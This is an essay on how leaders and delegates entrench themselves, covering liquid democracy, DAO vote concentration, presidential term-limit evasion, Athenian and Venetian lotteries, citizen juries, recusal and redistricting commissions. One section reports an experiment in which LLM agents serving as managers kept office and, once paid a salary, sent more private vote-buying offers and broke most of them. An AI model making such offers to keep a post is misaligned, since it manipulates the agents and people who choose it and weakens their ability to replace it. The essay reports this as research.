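The measure can also be described as a walk through the delegation network. A walker starts at a random member and at each stop either follows the delegation, with probability p, or quits. A member's power is proportional to the chance that the walker ever reaches them. PageRank, Google's original method for ranking web pages, also counts repeat visits, which inflates the scores of people whose delegations form a loop. Such loops are common enough to matter, since like-minded members sometimes create them on purpose so that whichever of them turns up can vote for the rest. Grossi and colleagues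 prove that their measure is the only one that meets five conditions, including that a member's power must not depend on whom she delegates to.

An older measure gives a similar result. Zhang and Grossi (2020), in *Power in Liquid Democracy*, consider four members who need three votes to pass a proposal, where one member casts all four votes. They ask how often she would be decisive if a coin flip determined whether each of the others joined or stayed out. If the votes reach her through a single chain of delegations, she needs the two members closest to her, which happens a quarter of the time. If all three members delegate to her directly, she needs any two of them, which happens half the time.

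Grossi and colleagues conclude that when members can suspend their delegations and vote directly, onward delegation itself limits a delegate's power. If each member delegates with probability p, a single chain of any length adds at most p/(1 − p) expected votes, which is no more than one if members vote directly at least half the time. Grossi and Nitsche (2025) warn in an earlier paper, *Delegations as Adaptive Representation Patterns*, that a limit on onward delegation could backfire. If the ten members of a chain, each delegating half the time, responded by delegating straight to the person at its end, her expected total would rise from about 2 votes to 6.

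The warning is useful, but the reassurance depends on high turnout. If members vote directly only once in 100 times, a very long chain is worth 100 votes, and a chain of ten is worth almost as much as if nobody could suspend a delegation. Turnout in many DAOs is closer to that than to one half. Average turnout can also hide the dangerous occasions, since someone who wants to force a decision through will choose a week when few members are watching. Nitsche is also one of the developers of LiquidFeedback, so he has an interest in showing that its design is safe. The mathematics is correct, but the turnout figure used in it deserves some scrutiny.

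### Expiring, split and quadratic delegation

A delegation that expires after, say, a year returns to its owner unless the owner renews it. This would help most where constituents have stopped paying attention, as many constituents of Cardano's departing delegates seem to have done. But expiry reduces concentration among delegates only if the popular ones have less attentive constituents than the rest. If every delegate loses 70 percent of their votes, their shares don't change, but total participation falls, and some DAOs already have too few delegated votes to reach a quorum. Expiry is also easy to defeat with a "renew all" button, which a wallet company that is also a delegate would have good reason to provide. There appear to be no published measurements of how expiry affects voting power.

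Members could also split a vote among several delegates. Bryan Ford, a computer scientist who proposed a form of liquid democracy in 2002, recommends this to guard against "accidental dictators", popular people who end up with far more power than anyone intended. *A Liquid Perspective on Democratic Choice* (Ford, 2018) cites the Pirate Party's professor as an example. Dey and colleagues show that a computer can also quickly find the best assignment of votes to delegates when votes can be split. However, in simulations by Gölz and colleagues, splitting barely lowered the heaviest weight compared with assigning each whole vote to one of the named delegates. They prefer whole votes because each constituent can then hold one identifiable person responsible.

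*Generalizing Liquid Democracy to multi-agent delegation* (2022) gives another reason to allow splitting. Ordinary liquid democracy often has no equilibrium, meaning that at least one member always wants to change their delegation in response to the others. The paper shows that an equilibrium always exists if members can split their votes and long delegation chains carry a penalty.

Letting holders split their votes does little to spread power if everyone chooses from the same short list. In the ten-delegate DAO from the start, the top two held 42 and 20 percent of the votes. If all their constituents split evenly between the two, each would hold 31 percent. The HHI would fall, but the same two people would still form a majority. The only live evidence is a single case, 0x, where holders can split their votes and delegation did spread power out. *Fairness in Token Delegation* adds that most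 people still give all their votes to one delegate where splitting is available.

Ford would therefore reward members for splitting their votes, by counting the square root of the share each delegate is given. A member who divides her vote equally between two delegates gives each √½, or 71 percent of a vote, so together they receive 1.41 votes. If she divides it among four, each receives half a vote and together they receive two. A celebrity whose supporters back only her would need twice as many supporters to match the combined total of four delegates whose supporters each split their vote evenly among the four.

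The celebrity could get around this rule by putting up three assistants who always vote as she does and asking her supporters to split their votes evenly among the four of them. This would double her power. With 99 assistants, or 99 invented people, she would have ten times her original power.

### Matching members with like-minded delegates

Concentration may also come from the way people find a delegate. The voting platform Tally lets visitors sort delegates by voting power, by number of delegations received or at random. *Fairness in Token Delegation* argues that the first two options send new votes to those who already have the most, and proposes showing members the delegates who share their interests. Its model is the Wahl-O-Mat, a German website that compares voters' opinions with party programmes. Ford cites a 2012 survey which found that 20 to 40 percent of voters in several European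 countries had used a similar site.

To find out what DAO members care about, the study collected discussions from the forums of 14 DAOs and tried to link the writers to blockchain accounts. Of 86,445 delegates on Tally, it could match only 284 by an exact name, 88 by a weaker resemblance and 73 by hand. Filtering left 15,259 posts from 391 accounts. A language model extracted keywords from the posts, and a clustering method sorted the accounts into five groups by interest: finance; governance; lending and trading on the Arbitrum network; the running of ENS; and new ideas such as digital collectibles.

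These groups are a weak basis for recommendations. The study gives sizes of 156, 111, 78 and 46 for four of them, which add up to 391 and leave nobody for the finance group. Two of the groups seem to reflect which DAO a person belongs to, and ENS members already know that ENS delegates are interested in ENS. People who post in forums also differ from the majority who don't, whose votes a matching tool would have to redirect.

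The study states that delegations are often misaligned with holders' priorities, but it doesn't report how often or test whether recommendations would change holders' choices. The idea is still worth testing, and a platform could do so by showing delegates in random order to half its visitors and comparing where the votes go. Delegates could game a matching tool by posting about popular subjects and then voting as they please, so the tool should use their voting records where possible. Whoever runs the tool would also gain influence over who becomes powerful. Ford suggests publishing the code for such tools and figures on how many people follow their advice.

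### One holder with many accounts

One person can defeat several of these rules by using multiple accounts, known as Sybil identities. Under a 5 percent cap, a holder with 42 percent of a DAO's tokens can spread them over nine accounts and keep every vote. Votes that grow with the square root of tokens fail in the same way as square-root rewards for blockchain nodes, because a large holder gains by splitting. A delegate with two accounts can ask constituents to name both, and the balancing algorithm will divide the votes between them even though the same person controls them. Damping and expiry don't reward splitting, but they do less to restrain a delegate with many loyal, direct constituents.

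Caps are therefore more promising in organisations that know who their members are, such as a union, a cooperative or a block of flats, than in a DAO that anyone can join under any number of names. A DAO could check identities, but it would then have to trust whoever does the checking, as the impossibility theorem for open blockchains implies. Even with an accurate list of members, related organisations such as Yoroi and EMURGO could together exceed the limit for a single member, because each would get its own allowance.

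## Do elections, term limits or lotteries keep leaders from staying on?

A cap limits how many votes a delegate can hold, but not for how long. Someone with a modest number of votes can chair an organisation for thirty years and may become the only person who knows how to run it. Elections, term limits and lotteries all set a point at which an office-holder might have to leave, but each leaves her different ways to stay.

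### Why incumbents win elections

Suppose 40 of an association's 100 members want to keep their chair, 35 support one challenger and 25 support another. If the candidate with the most votes wins, the chair stays even though 60 members want a new one. A second round between the top two would probably remove her. So would two votes, first on whether she should go and then on who should replace her.

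Incumbents have advantages against a single opponent too. They have names that members know and can do favours, and strong challengers often wait until the post is vacant. But a high re-election rate doesn't prove that holding office helps them win, because an incumbent has won before and may be the better candidate.

The economist David Lee got around this problem in a 2008 study of US House elections by comparing districts that a party had barely won with districts it had barely lost. A candidate with 50.1 percent of the vote is unlikely to be much better than one with 49.9, so luck largely decided which party held the seat. At the next election, the party's share of the vote was about 8 percentage points higher in the districts it had barely won than in those it had barely lost, enough to turn an even race into one of 54 to 46.

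Incumbents don't have this advantage everywhere. In 2009, Yogesh Uppal used a similar comparison for Indian state elections and found that since 1991, incumbents had been less likely to win than comparable challengers. Voters who routinely vote incumbents out prevent entrenchment, but they give office-holders little reason to govern well.

### AI agents that kept their managers

*The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (Seyedin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) tests elections on groups of five AI agents. In its Hierarchical Game, each agent gets 20 tokens a round and decides how many to put into a common pool. The researchers multiply the pool by 1.6 and divide it equally among the five. An agent gets back only 0.32 of each token it contributes, so a selfish agent gives nothing, although each agent would end the round with 32 tokens if all five gave everything.

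One agent serves as manager, sees what each agent gave, and can spend up to 10 tokens on fines and up to 10 on rewards. Each token spent changes another agent's income by three. Every five rounds the agents hold an election. The incumbent defends its record, the candidates give speeches and may send private offers to voters, and the candidate with the most votes wins.

In groups whose agents all ran on the same model, none of the 27 elections replaced a manager. In groups that mixed five models, 4 of 48 elections did, and in those four the job passed between Grok and Claude. Incumbents won without unanimous support because challengers split the opposing vote, as in the association of 100. With five voters, an incumbent can win with two votes if the other three go to different candidates.

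Seyedin and colleagues conclude that such groups need diversity to be governed well, but their sample is too small to establish this. If the four changes of manager had been distributed at random among the 75 elections, there would have been about a 16 percent chance of all four occurring in the mixed groups. They also report fewer elections than six models with five runs each should have produced, and don't explain why.

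It's also unclear whether the agents should have replaced their managers. In a group built from one model, every challenger is a copy of the incumbent, so the voters would gain very little from a change. In the mixed groups, 99 to 100 percent of agents were already contributing something each round. A better test would be to install a manager that fines agents unfairly and measure how long the voters take to remove it.

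The researchers then offered the manager a salary of 5 tokens a round. Without the salary, Claude agents had sent 20 private deal offers per 100 turns and Qwen agents had sent 12, while agents running on the other four models had sent none. The salary raised Claude's rate to 23.8 and Qwen's to 26. Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok agents also began making offers, though far fewer, and GPT-4o agents still made none. The parties kept only 18 percent of the deals that the researchers could trace.

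This fits the experience of the printers' union, where a president earned little more than a member and had less reason to cling to the job. However, some of the deals look harmless. One message the researchers classed as a deal offer asked for a vote and promised to reward agents who cooperated, which is an ordinary campaign promise. The researchers had not yet checked these categories against human judgement. All six models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are older than the best models of late 2026, which may behave differently.

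Elections looked better in an experiment from four months earlier. In *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026), AI agents share a renewable resource, like fishers on a lake. The stock regrows after each harvest, but the game ends if the agents take too much. In the paper's AgentElect simulations, candidates propose a harvesting policy each cycle and the other agents vote. Groups with elected leaders harvested 55.4 percent more in total than groups without leaders, and 16.7 percent more than groups with a fixed leader.

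The average for fixed leaders covers very different cases, because the researchers assigned each leader a character. These are the results for groups of eight GPT-4o agents whose instructions encouraged honesty:

| Leadership | Average total harvest |
|---|---|
| None | 118 |
| Fixed, tries to outdo the others | 101 |
| Fixed, looks after itself | 165 |
| Fixed, puts the others first | 182 |
| Fixed, looks after the whole group | 221 |
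| Elected | 179 |

Groups did better under a good permanent leader than under an elected one, but worse under a bad permanent leader than with no leader. Elections protected groups against bad leaders, because voters nearly always rejected the most competitive candidates. If members could be certain of recognising a good leader, they would do better to appoint one for life, but in practice they can't be certain, and leaders can change after they take office.

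The two experiments are compatible, since voters may choose well the first time and still find it hard to change their minds later. Faulkner and colleagues gave voters four clearly different candidates and measured how well the group did. They report no turnover, and the leaders in their experiment had no power to punish anyone, so an incumbent had little to defend.

### How presidents outlast their limits

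A term limit would have removed the chair, who had 40 votes, even if her 60 opponents couldn't agree on a successor. But someone has to enforce the limit, and the leader who has the most reason to break it also runs the organisation.

*The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion* (Versteeg, Horley and colleagues, 2020) covers 234 cases in 106 countries in which a presidential term limit came due between 2000 and August 2018. About a third of the presidents who reached the end of their last permitted term tried to stay in office, or about half when the strongest democracies are excluded. Two-thirds of the 60 attempts succeeded.

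| Main method | Attempts | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| Amend the constitution | 40 | 25 |
| Adopt a new constitution and restart the count | 5 | 5 |
| Have the courts reinterpret the limit | 6 | 5 |
| Install a successor and keep control | 6 | 2 |
| Postpone the election | 3 | 3 |

The limit held in roughly four cases out of five. A president can't use the success rates to choose a method, because presidents who can write a new constitution or count on the judges are already very powerful. One who has to look for a loyal successor probably has no better option, and successors often turn on their patrons. In Ecuador, Rafael Correa backed Lenín Moreno for president in 2017. The next year, Moreno called a referendum that restored term limits and kept Correa from running again.

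No leader in the data simply ignored the constitution. Versteeg and colleagues think this is because a breach would be easy to see. China's government routinely violates the constitution's promise of free speech without amending it, but in 2018 it removed the limit on presidential terms five years before Xi Jinping would have reached it. A term limit therefore solves part of the monitoring problem, because members who would never read the accounts can still tell when a leader has served two terms.

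Colombia's Constitutional Court was the only court to stop a president's attempt to stay on, when it kept Álvaro Uribe from seeking a third term in 2010. In 30 percent of the successful cases, courts helped the president stay. Popular resistance defeated most of the amendments that failed, and in Burkina Faso and Paraguay protesters set fire to the parliament. An amendment gives opponents a public event and a date to organise around, which a court ruling usually doesn't.

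The count also leaves out presidents who never tried to stay past their limit. Jerry Rawlings of Ghana admitted that he had wanted to stay but knew the attempt would never succeed. His case resembles the rumoured plot against Ignaz Auer in the German party, except that there the challengers gave up before a vote. If many presidents reasoned like Rawlings, term limits work better than they appear to from the count of attempts.

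More recent cases are discouraging. *Overstaying Their Welcome*, a report for the democracy watchdog Freedom House (Grothe and Vaughan 2026), counts at least 36 countries whose current leader changed the limits or benefited from a change. In July 2025, El Salvador's legislature, full of President Nayib Bukele's loyalists, abolished term limits and lengthened the president's term from five years to six. That October, Chad's military government abolished its limits, and Djibouti's lawmakers removed the maximum age for candidates so that Ismail Omar Guelleh, in office since 1999, could run for a sixth term.

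Uganda's Yoweri Museveni took power in 1986 and blamed Africa's problems on "leaders who want to overstay in power." Parliament removed the two-term limit in 2005 and the age limit in 2017, and he won another election in January 2026.

A leader can also get around a term limit by moving power to an office that has none, which is harder to guard against. In Togo, President Faure Gnassingbé accepted a constitution with term limits in 2019, after mass protests. According to Review of Democracy's *Voting for Togo’s Personalist Dictatorship* (2025), his party then won 108 of 113 seats in the National Assembly, which voted 87 to 0 to adopt a new constitution. It took away citizens' right to vote for president and gave sweeping executive power to a new post without a term limit, which Gnassingbé now holds. An organisation that limits its chair's terms but not its chief executive's is open to the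 same move.

The Journal of Democracy reports that 30 of Africa's 54 countries now have no presidential term limit, although more than three-quarters of people in 34 African countries support having one. Limits work in other African countries. *Holding the Line*, published by the National Democratic Institute, an American organisation that supports democracy abroad, lists Benin, Botswana, Ghana and Kenya among those that have consistently respected them.

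In Senegal, the Constitutional Council blocked President Macky Sall's attempt to delay the election of February 2024, and the vote took place in March. Courts have a poor record overall, and in this exception strong protest from civil society supported the judges. Grothe and Vaughan note that over 85 percent of the presidents who tried to stay in office longer govern countries that Freedom House rates "Not Free". Term limits seem to hold best in the countries that need them least, where other institutions can also restrain a president.

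Dixon and Landau (2020), in *Constitutional End Games*, recommend a milder limit that bans only consecutive terms. A president who can come back later has less reason to fight the rule, and rivals gain strength in the meantime. Such a limit didn't stop Vladimir Putin, who stepped down as president in 2008, became prime minister, and returned as president in 2012. But four of the six leaders who relied on a placeholder to keep power failed, so the milder limit can still be a reasonable choice. An organisation could reduce the risk by barring former leaders from its other senior posts during the break.

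### What a forced departure costs

A treasurer who enjoys her job and hopes to keep it has a reason not to steal, but a term limit removes that reason in her last permitted year. Under an eight-year limit, a completely selfish treasurer may serve honestly for seven years and then steal from the association in the eighth.

In 1995, Timothy Besley and Anne Case tested whether the possibility of re-election affects how governors behave. Using data from 1950 to 1986, they compared American governors who could run again with governors who couldn't. Taxes and spending were higher when a term limit prevented a Democratic governor from running again, but they didn't find the same response among Republicans. Higher taxes don't necessarily mean worse government, so this is better evidence that re-election influences governors than that term limits harm the public.

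A 2011 study by James Alt, Ethan Bueno de Mesquita and Shanna Rose separates two effects of term limits on governors, the loss of the incentive to win re-election and the loss of experience. Some states allow governors one term and others two, so only some first-term governors can run again. States had faster economic growth and lower taxes and borrowing costs under governors who could run again than under governors with equal time in office who could not. Second-term governors also did better than first-term governors with the same prospects of re-election, partly because they had more experience and partly because voters had already removed some of the weaker governors. A one-term limit therefore gives up the benefits of a second term as well as the incentive to win one.

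Term limits can also shift power to people who never have to leave. John Carey and colleagues surveyed legislators in all 50 American states in 2002 and found that term limits weakened party leaders and committee chairs, while governors and the bureaucracy gained influence. A new legislator who needs to learn how the budget works must often ask a permanent official. In an association, that person might be the office manager.

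When a leader can't run again, a relative sometimes runs for office. In 1966, Alabama didn't allow Governor George Wallace a second consecutive term, so his wife Lurleen ran in his place and won. When Indonesian party leaders kept President Joko Widodo from seeking a third term, the country's Constitutional Court made an exception to the minimum age that let his son run for vice president.

Some of these drawbacks are avoidable. An organisation can pay part of an officer's salary a few years after she leaves, provided an audit finds nothing wrong. It can also stagger terms so that somebody experienced is always on the board, and apply term limits to senior staff.

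Rotation goes further by giving each member a turn. Early English unions used it. Seyedin and colleagues tried it on their AI agents by passing the manager's job to the next agent every round. Cooperation was lowest under rotating managers, higher under elected ones and highest under a permanent one. One possible reason is that a rotating manager has to wait five rounds for its next turn before it can follow up on a warning.

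This result is weaker evidence against rotation than it sounds, because Seyedin and colleagues counted an agent as cooperating if it gave even one token. With three of the six models, agents earned more under rotating managers than under elected ones. Averaged over all six, agents gained 302 tokens with a permanent manager, 299 with a rotating one and 295 with an elected one. If those small differences are real, rotating managers instead of keeping a permanent one would lower a group's earnings by about 1 percent and prevent any manager from becoming entrenched.

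### Drawing lots in Athens

Rotation works in a small group, where everyone's turn comes soon, and a lottery can have much the same effect in a large one. In the fourth century BC, the Athenians used lotteries to fill most public offices, including the Council of 500, which prepared the assembly's business. Each of the city's ten tribes supplied 50 members a year. A man could serve on the council no more than twice in his life and could hold most other civil offices only once. Citizens questioned him before he took office and audited him when he left.

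The Athenians drew juries by lot on the morning of a trial, so nobody could know in advance which jurors to bribe. Volunteers put bronze tickets with their names into rows of slots in a stone slab. An official then released black and white balls one at a time from a tube beside the slab, and each ball's colour determined whether a whole row served or went home.

In *Sortition as Anti-Corruption*, the political theorist Bagg argues that such lotteries, known as *sortition*, were rarely meant to produce a body that resembles the population. People today often defend them for that reason. Bagg cites Oliver Dowlen's historical work for the claim that the Athenians introduced lotteries mainly to make it hard for anyone to systematically promote himself or his followers.

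The Athenians elected their generals rather than choosing them by lottery. Generals could stand again each year, and Pericles won about fifteen years in a row. Skilled speakers could also lead the assembly without holding any office. People could therefore still have long political careers, but outside the posts filled by lottery. Women, slaves and foreign residents had no part in either the lottery or the elections.

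### Ten rounds to elect a doge

From 1268 until the republic fell in 1797, Venice chose its head of state, the doge, in ten rounds of lotteries and votes. The electors were members of the Great Council aged 30 or over, who numbered 480 in 1268. No group of electors could include two members of the same family.

| Round | Who takes part | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | All 480 | A lottery picks 30 of them |
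| 2 | The 30 | A lottery picks 9 of them |
| 3 | The 9 | They elect 40, each with at least 7 approvals |
| 4 | The 40 | A lottery picks 12 of them |
| 5 | The 12 | They elect 25, each with at least 9 approvals |
| 6 | The 25 | A lottery picks 9 of them |
| 7 | The 9 | They elect 45, each with at least 7 approvals |
| 8 | The 45 | A lottery picks 11 of them |
| 9 | The 11 | They elect 41, each with at least 9 approvals |
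| 10 | The 41 | They elect the doge with at least 25 approvals |

Mowbray and Gollmann (2007), in *Electing the Doge of Venice*, calculated a smaller faction's chance of winning under the Venetian procedure. They assume two factions, each with its own candidate, whose members never switch sides. Under ordinary majority voting, the smaller faction always loses. Under the Venetian procedure, their formula gives a faction with 20 percent of a large electorate a 7 percent chance of winning, one with 30 percent a 19 percent chance, and one with 40 percent a 33 percent chance.

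The minority also gained bargaining power. In the third round, each new elector needed the approval of seven of the nine, so any three could block the choice. A faction of 138 out of 480, or 29 percent, was more likely than not to be able to force the majority to negotiate. Molinari argues in *How the Republic of Venice chose its Doge* that sharing power this way may have helped keep the republic stable. That is plausible, but Venice had many other unusual features, and a mathematical model can't show which of them mattered.

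The Venetian procedure made it harder for a briber to guarantee a result but easier to buy a small chance of one. If everyone else opposed his candidate, buying just over half the electorate would guarantee a win under majority rule, and buying any less would be useless. Under the Venetian procedure, he would have to buy about 77 percent for a 90 percent chance of winning, but 23 percent would give him a 10 percent chance. He also couldn't save money by bribing only the final 41 electors, because he couldn't know in advance who they would be.

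In Venice, a member of the council drew the lots at first, and from 1328 a boy did. On election day, the youngest member of the inner council prayed at St Mark's Basilica and picked the first boy he saw afterwards. Mowbray and Gollmann point out that a faction could have trained a boy to rig the draw and placed him where the councillor would see him first. Whoever controls the random numbers in a modern lottery could rig it too.

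The lotteries also failed to prevent manoeuvring in the last round. In 1423, Francesco Foscari went from 17 approvals in the ninth ballot to 26 in the tenth. His supporters had allegedly voted for a candidate nobody wanted, which led others to back Foscari as an alternative, and his supporters then suddenly switched to him. He remained doge for 34 years, longer than any other doge.

Doges held office for life, but the 75 elected under this procedure served just under seven years on average, compared with more than eleven for their predecessors. Voters seem to have chosen old men on purpose, which amounted to an informal term limit.

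Only two of the doges chosen in those 75 elections came from the same family as their predecessor, compared with seven of the 43 earlier doges. The lotteries don't deserve credit for this, because Venice had stopped letting doges appoint a co-regent in the eleventh century, and no family had produced two doges in a row between then and 1268.

The wider aristocracy stayed in charge. In 1297 Venice closed the list of families with a right to sit on the Great Council, making it much harder for new families to join. Of the 75 doges, 70 came from families that already had a seat that year. The lotteries kept one faction of nobles from shutting out the others, but everyone else in Venice was excluded from them. A cooperative that stops admitting members can likewise treat its existing members equally while excluding everyone else.

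An organisation can copy the procedure in seven rounds. A lottery picks nine electors, who elect 45 people with seven approvals each. These two steps happen three times, and the last 45 choose the leader. In Mowbray and Gollmann's model, this shorter version gives practically the same results as the original. They suspect that the extra complexity served as a public ritual in which the nobles showed one another that they took the choice seriously and would accept the outcome.

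### Citizens as overseers

Some modern reformers want to replace one or all chambers of a parliament with citizens drawn by lot. Bagg agrees with them about the problem, which is that wealthy interests can help friendly candidates into office, pressure officials who want a long career, and rely on most politicians coming from similar circles. A citizen who serves only once is much less exposed to these influences.

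But he thinks a legislature is the wrong place to put such citizens. Writing laws means choosing among countless subjects and trading each against the others, and even talented people would need years to learn it. Members who serve that long become politicians, while those who serve briefly depend on the staff and experts who brief them. Splitting the work into single topics doesn't help, because somebody then has to decide how much money and time each topic gets. Lobbyists would soon court the staff instead of the members.

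Bagg proposes *citizen oversight juries* instead. Like a trial jury, each would hear rival sides in a particular case and decide it by a clear standard. In the association of 100 members, a jury might decide whether the chair broke the rules by giving a contract to her brother's firm, but it wouldn't write next year's budget.

Such a jury would also weaken the incentive problem that stopped the club members from investigating a theft. Each member had only about a 2.5 percent chance of casting the deciding vote. On the same assumptions, each of 13 jurors would have a 23 percent chance, and the club could pay them for their time, so they would have good reason to listen. They would also have no post to lose if they annoyed the chair.

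A jury of 13 would be a poor sample of the members' opinions. If 40 of the 100 members support the chair, her supporters would form a majority of the jury about one time in five. Bagg doesn't consider this a fatal flaw, because he values jurors for their independence rather than for how well they represent the public. The association could also require ten of the 13 votes for a decision, though this would make it harder to rule against any chair, including a guilty one.

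*Bagg: Citizen oversight juries* (2022), a post on the pro-lottery blog Equality by Lot, calls Bagg's proposal elitist and its role for citizens too restricted. The complaint has some merit, because if officials decide which cases reach a jury, they can keep the embarrassing ones away from it. Letting any 20 members bring a case would partly solve this problem.

American grand juries are a discouraging precedent for oversight by randomly selected citizens. The jurors decide only whether there is enough evidence to charge someone with a crime, and they normally hear only the prosecutor's side. In 2010, federal prosecutors pursued about 162,000 cases, and grand juries refused to indict in 11. Grand juries do still refuse sometimes. In August 2025, one in Washington declined to indict a man who had thrown a sandwich at a federal officer. But giving ordinary citizens a simple question is evidently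 not enough, and an oversight jury would also need someone to argue the other side.

Another objection is that nobody can vote jurors out. Elected politicians have to face the people they have disappointed, whereas jurors are strangers whose decision everyone else must accept without having chosen them. This seems a serious concern for a legislature chosen by lot. It matters less for a jury that decides one case, gives its reasons in public and then dissolves, because nobody stays in office. An appeal to a second jury could correct some of its mistakes.

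### What recent assemblies achieved

Most modern experience with lotteries comes from *citizens' assemblies*, in which randomly selected people study a question for several weekends and then make recommendations. These assemblies show that ordinary people can handle difficult subjects. In 2017, an Irish assembly of 99 citizens recommended far more liberal abortion laws than most politicians had been willing to support, and in 2018 two-thirds of the electorate who turned out voted to remove the constitutional ban.

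Governments have kept control over what to do with the proposals of citizens' assemblies chosen by lottery. France's climate convention of 150 citizens produced 149 proposals in 2020. President Emmanuel Macron had promised to pass them on "without filter", but his government dropped or weakened many of them. The following year, the members gave the government's response an average mark of 3.3 out of 10.

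In Ireland, a later assembly recommended replacing the constitution's reference to women's duties in the home with a duty on the state to support care. The government put a weaker wording to a referendum in March 2024, and 74 percent voted no. It isn't clear how many of those voters would have accepted the assembly's version.

Participation is uneven as well. Bailey Flanigan, Paul Gölz and colleagues reported in 2021 that typically only 2 to 5 percent of the people invited to an assembly are willing to serve. Organisers correct for this with quotas for traits such as age, sex and education, and Flanigan and colleagues designed an algorithm that fills the quotas while keeping volunteers' chances of selection as equal as possible. But quotas can't correct for imbalances in traits that nobody records, so a retired teacher who enjoys politics may take the place of one who doesn't. Compulsory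 service with pay and childcare would reduce the problem, as it does for trial juries.

Like a cap on votes, a lottery needs a reliable list of members, which most DAOs lack. If a DAO picked accounts at random, someone with a thousand accounts would have a thousand chances of being chosen. If it picked tokens at random, the largest holders would dominate the jury as they already dominate the votes.

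None of these assemblies had the job Bagg describes, so they provide little evidence about whether a jury could restrain a leader who wants to stay. The closest may be the permanent council of 24 citizens that the German-speaking part of Belgium has had since 2019. Its members are chosen by lot from people who have served on earlier assemblies, and each serves 18 months. The council chooses the subjects for new assemblies and follows up on what politicians do with their recommendations, so the government no longer controls the agenda alone. But the regional parliament created the council by decree and could abolish it the same way.

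## Who should control the rules that operators live under?

Elections, term limits and caps on votes, like the Belgian citizens' council, are weak safeguards if the people they restrain can rewrite or abolish them. One response is to let people who have less to gain from the rules decide them.

### Stepping aside

*Recusal* means taking no part in a decision in which one has a personal interest. In the early 1600s, London's College of Physicians fined and jailed a doctor named Thomas Bonham for practising without its licence. In 1610 the judge Edward Coke sided with Bonham, partly because the college, which kept half of such fines, had acted as judge in its own case.

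Recusal changes how much support a proposal needs from other delegates. Suppose the delegate with 42 percent of the votes in the ten-delegate DAO asks for a grant. If that delegate can vote, allies with another 9 percent are enough to approve it. If the delegate has to abstain, the grant needs more than half of the remaining 58 percent, which is more than 29 percent of all votes.

Company law bans a less obvious kind of self-voting, in which directors vote shares that the company has bought back. They would be using shareholders' money to re-elect themselves. Delaware, where most large American companies are registered, doesn't let a company vote its own shares or count them toward a quorum. The ban also covers shares held by a subsidiary, since that would be the easiest way around it. A DAO could treat the tokens in its treasury the same way.

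People can easily evade recusal. Someone with several accounts can abstain with one and vote with the rest, which is why the failure of Aave's disclosure rule mattered. Two delegates who both want grants can each abstain on their own request and vote for the other's. A majority can also use the rule against its critics by declaring that those critics have a conflict of interest.

Sometimes nobody who could decide a question is disinterested. In 1980 the US Supreme Court had to decide whether Congress could cancel pay rises for federal judges. Every federal judge had a stake in the answer, so the justices heard the case themselves under the *rule of necessity*, an old exception to the bar on judging one's own case. They found for the judges on two of the four years in dispute.

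Recusal also covers only decisions that come to a vote. Han, Lee and Li (2025) point out in *A Review of DAO Governance* that Uniswap's DAO neither proposed nor voted on major updates such as the protocol's third version. Uniswap Labs, a company that earns money from users' transactions, did most of the development. A strict conflict-of-interest rule for the DAO's votes would not have applied to that work.

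### Commissions that draw electoral maps

Suppose the association's 100 members elect a board of five, one from each of five regions with 20 members. Forty members support the present board and 60 oppose it. If every region has eight supporters and 12 opponents, the board loses all five seats. But if the board can redraw the regions, it can keep three of the seats by putting 11 supporters and nine opponents in each of three regions.

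Americans call this gerrymandering, and in most states the legislature draws the districts. California's legislators drew the 2001 map to protect incumbents of both parties. From 2002 to 2010, only one of the state's 53 US House seats changed party.

Californians then gave the job to a commission of 14 citizens, with five Democrats, five Republicans and four members of neither party. State auditors screen the applicants and exclude recent candidates, lobbyists and large donors. Legislative leaders can strike some names from the pool. A lottery picks the first eight members, who choose the other six. A map needs nine votes, including three from each group, and commissioners can't run for office for the next ten years.

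Seven of California's House members lost their seats in 2012, in the first election under the commission's map. The map was not the only cause. The state also introduced a primary that year in which the top two candidates advance regardless of party, and four of the seven lost in November to a fellow Democrat.

Researchers who have made broader comparisons disagree about how much commissions help. Jamie Carson and colleagues studied House elections from 1972 to 2012 and found closer races in districts drawn by commissions or courts than in those drawn by legislatures. Seth Masket and colleagues studied state legislatures in 2012 and concluded that who drew the lines made little difference. One reason may be that Democrats and Republicans often live in different places, so even a fair map has many safe seats. The states that adopted commissions also weren't a random sample.

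The clearest evidence is about the national effects of partisan map-drawing. Christopher Kenny and colleagues (2023) compared the maps drawn after the 2020 census with thousands of simulated neutral ones. The two parties' gerrymanders mostly cancelled out, leaving Republicans with about two extra House seats, but they made elections less competitive. The loss of competition matters more for entrenchment, because a safe seat protects its holder whichever party gains overall.

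Politicians have tried to influence redistricting commissions in several ways. In 2011 Arizona's governor and Senate removed the independent chair of the state's commission while it was working on maps that Republicans disliked. The state's Supreme Court reinstated her within three weeks. That same year, the news organisation ProPublica reported that California Democrats had set up or recruited groups that posed as ordinary local residents and asked the state's commission for districts that suited the party's incumbents. Although the commissioners had no stake in the result, they depended on others for information.

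In 2024, reformers in Ohio proposed replacing the state's redistricting commission, made up of politicians, with one made up of citizens. A board controlled by the governing party wrote the ballot summary, which told voters that the new commission would be "required to gerrymander". The proposal lost with about 46 percent of the vote.

A commission can also fail without being captured, because other states don't have one. In 2025 Texas Republicans redrew their state's map to gain House seats, and about 64 percent of California's voters responded by shelving their commission's congressional map until after the 2030 election and adopting one that helps Democrats. The commission's supporters decided that keeping its map would put them at too great a disadvantage while their opponents kept drawing their own districts.

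### Courts and the channels of change

Alabama's constitution required new legislative districts every ten years, but by the early 1960s the legislature had not drawn any since 1901. The largest Senate district had about 41 times as many people as the smallest, and a quarter of the population could elect a majority in either house. The other three-quarters couldn't fix this by voting, because new districts needed the approval of legislators who owed their seats to the old ones. In 1964 the US Supreme Court ordered districts of roughly equal population.

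In *Democracy and Distrust* (1980), John Hart Ely argued that judges should normally leave policy to elected politicians, even when they dislike it, but should step in when the people in power block the channels through which voters could replace them. He compared the judge to a referee, who intervenes when a team cheats but not when the wrong team scores. Ely gave this role to judges because he thought no politician could impartially judge the rules for replacing politicians.

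Stephen Ansolabehere, Alan Gerber and James Snyder reported in 2002 that the equal-population rulings shifted roughly $7 billion a year in state funding to counties that gained seats. Unlike most evidence on remedies for entrenchment, their study compares the same places before and after the change.

Samuel Issacharoff and Richard Pildes wanted judges to go further. Their article *Politics as Markets* (1998) borrows the word *lock-up* from takeover law, where it means a deal managers make with a friendly bidder to discourage other bidders. A partisan lock-up is a rule that protects the dominant party, or both large parties, from competition.

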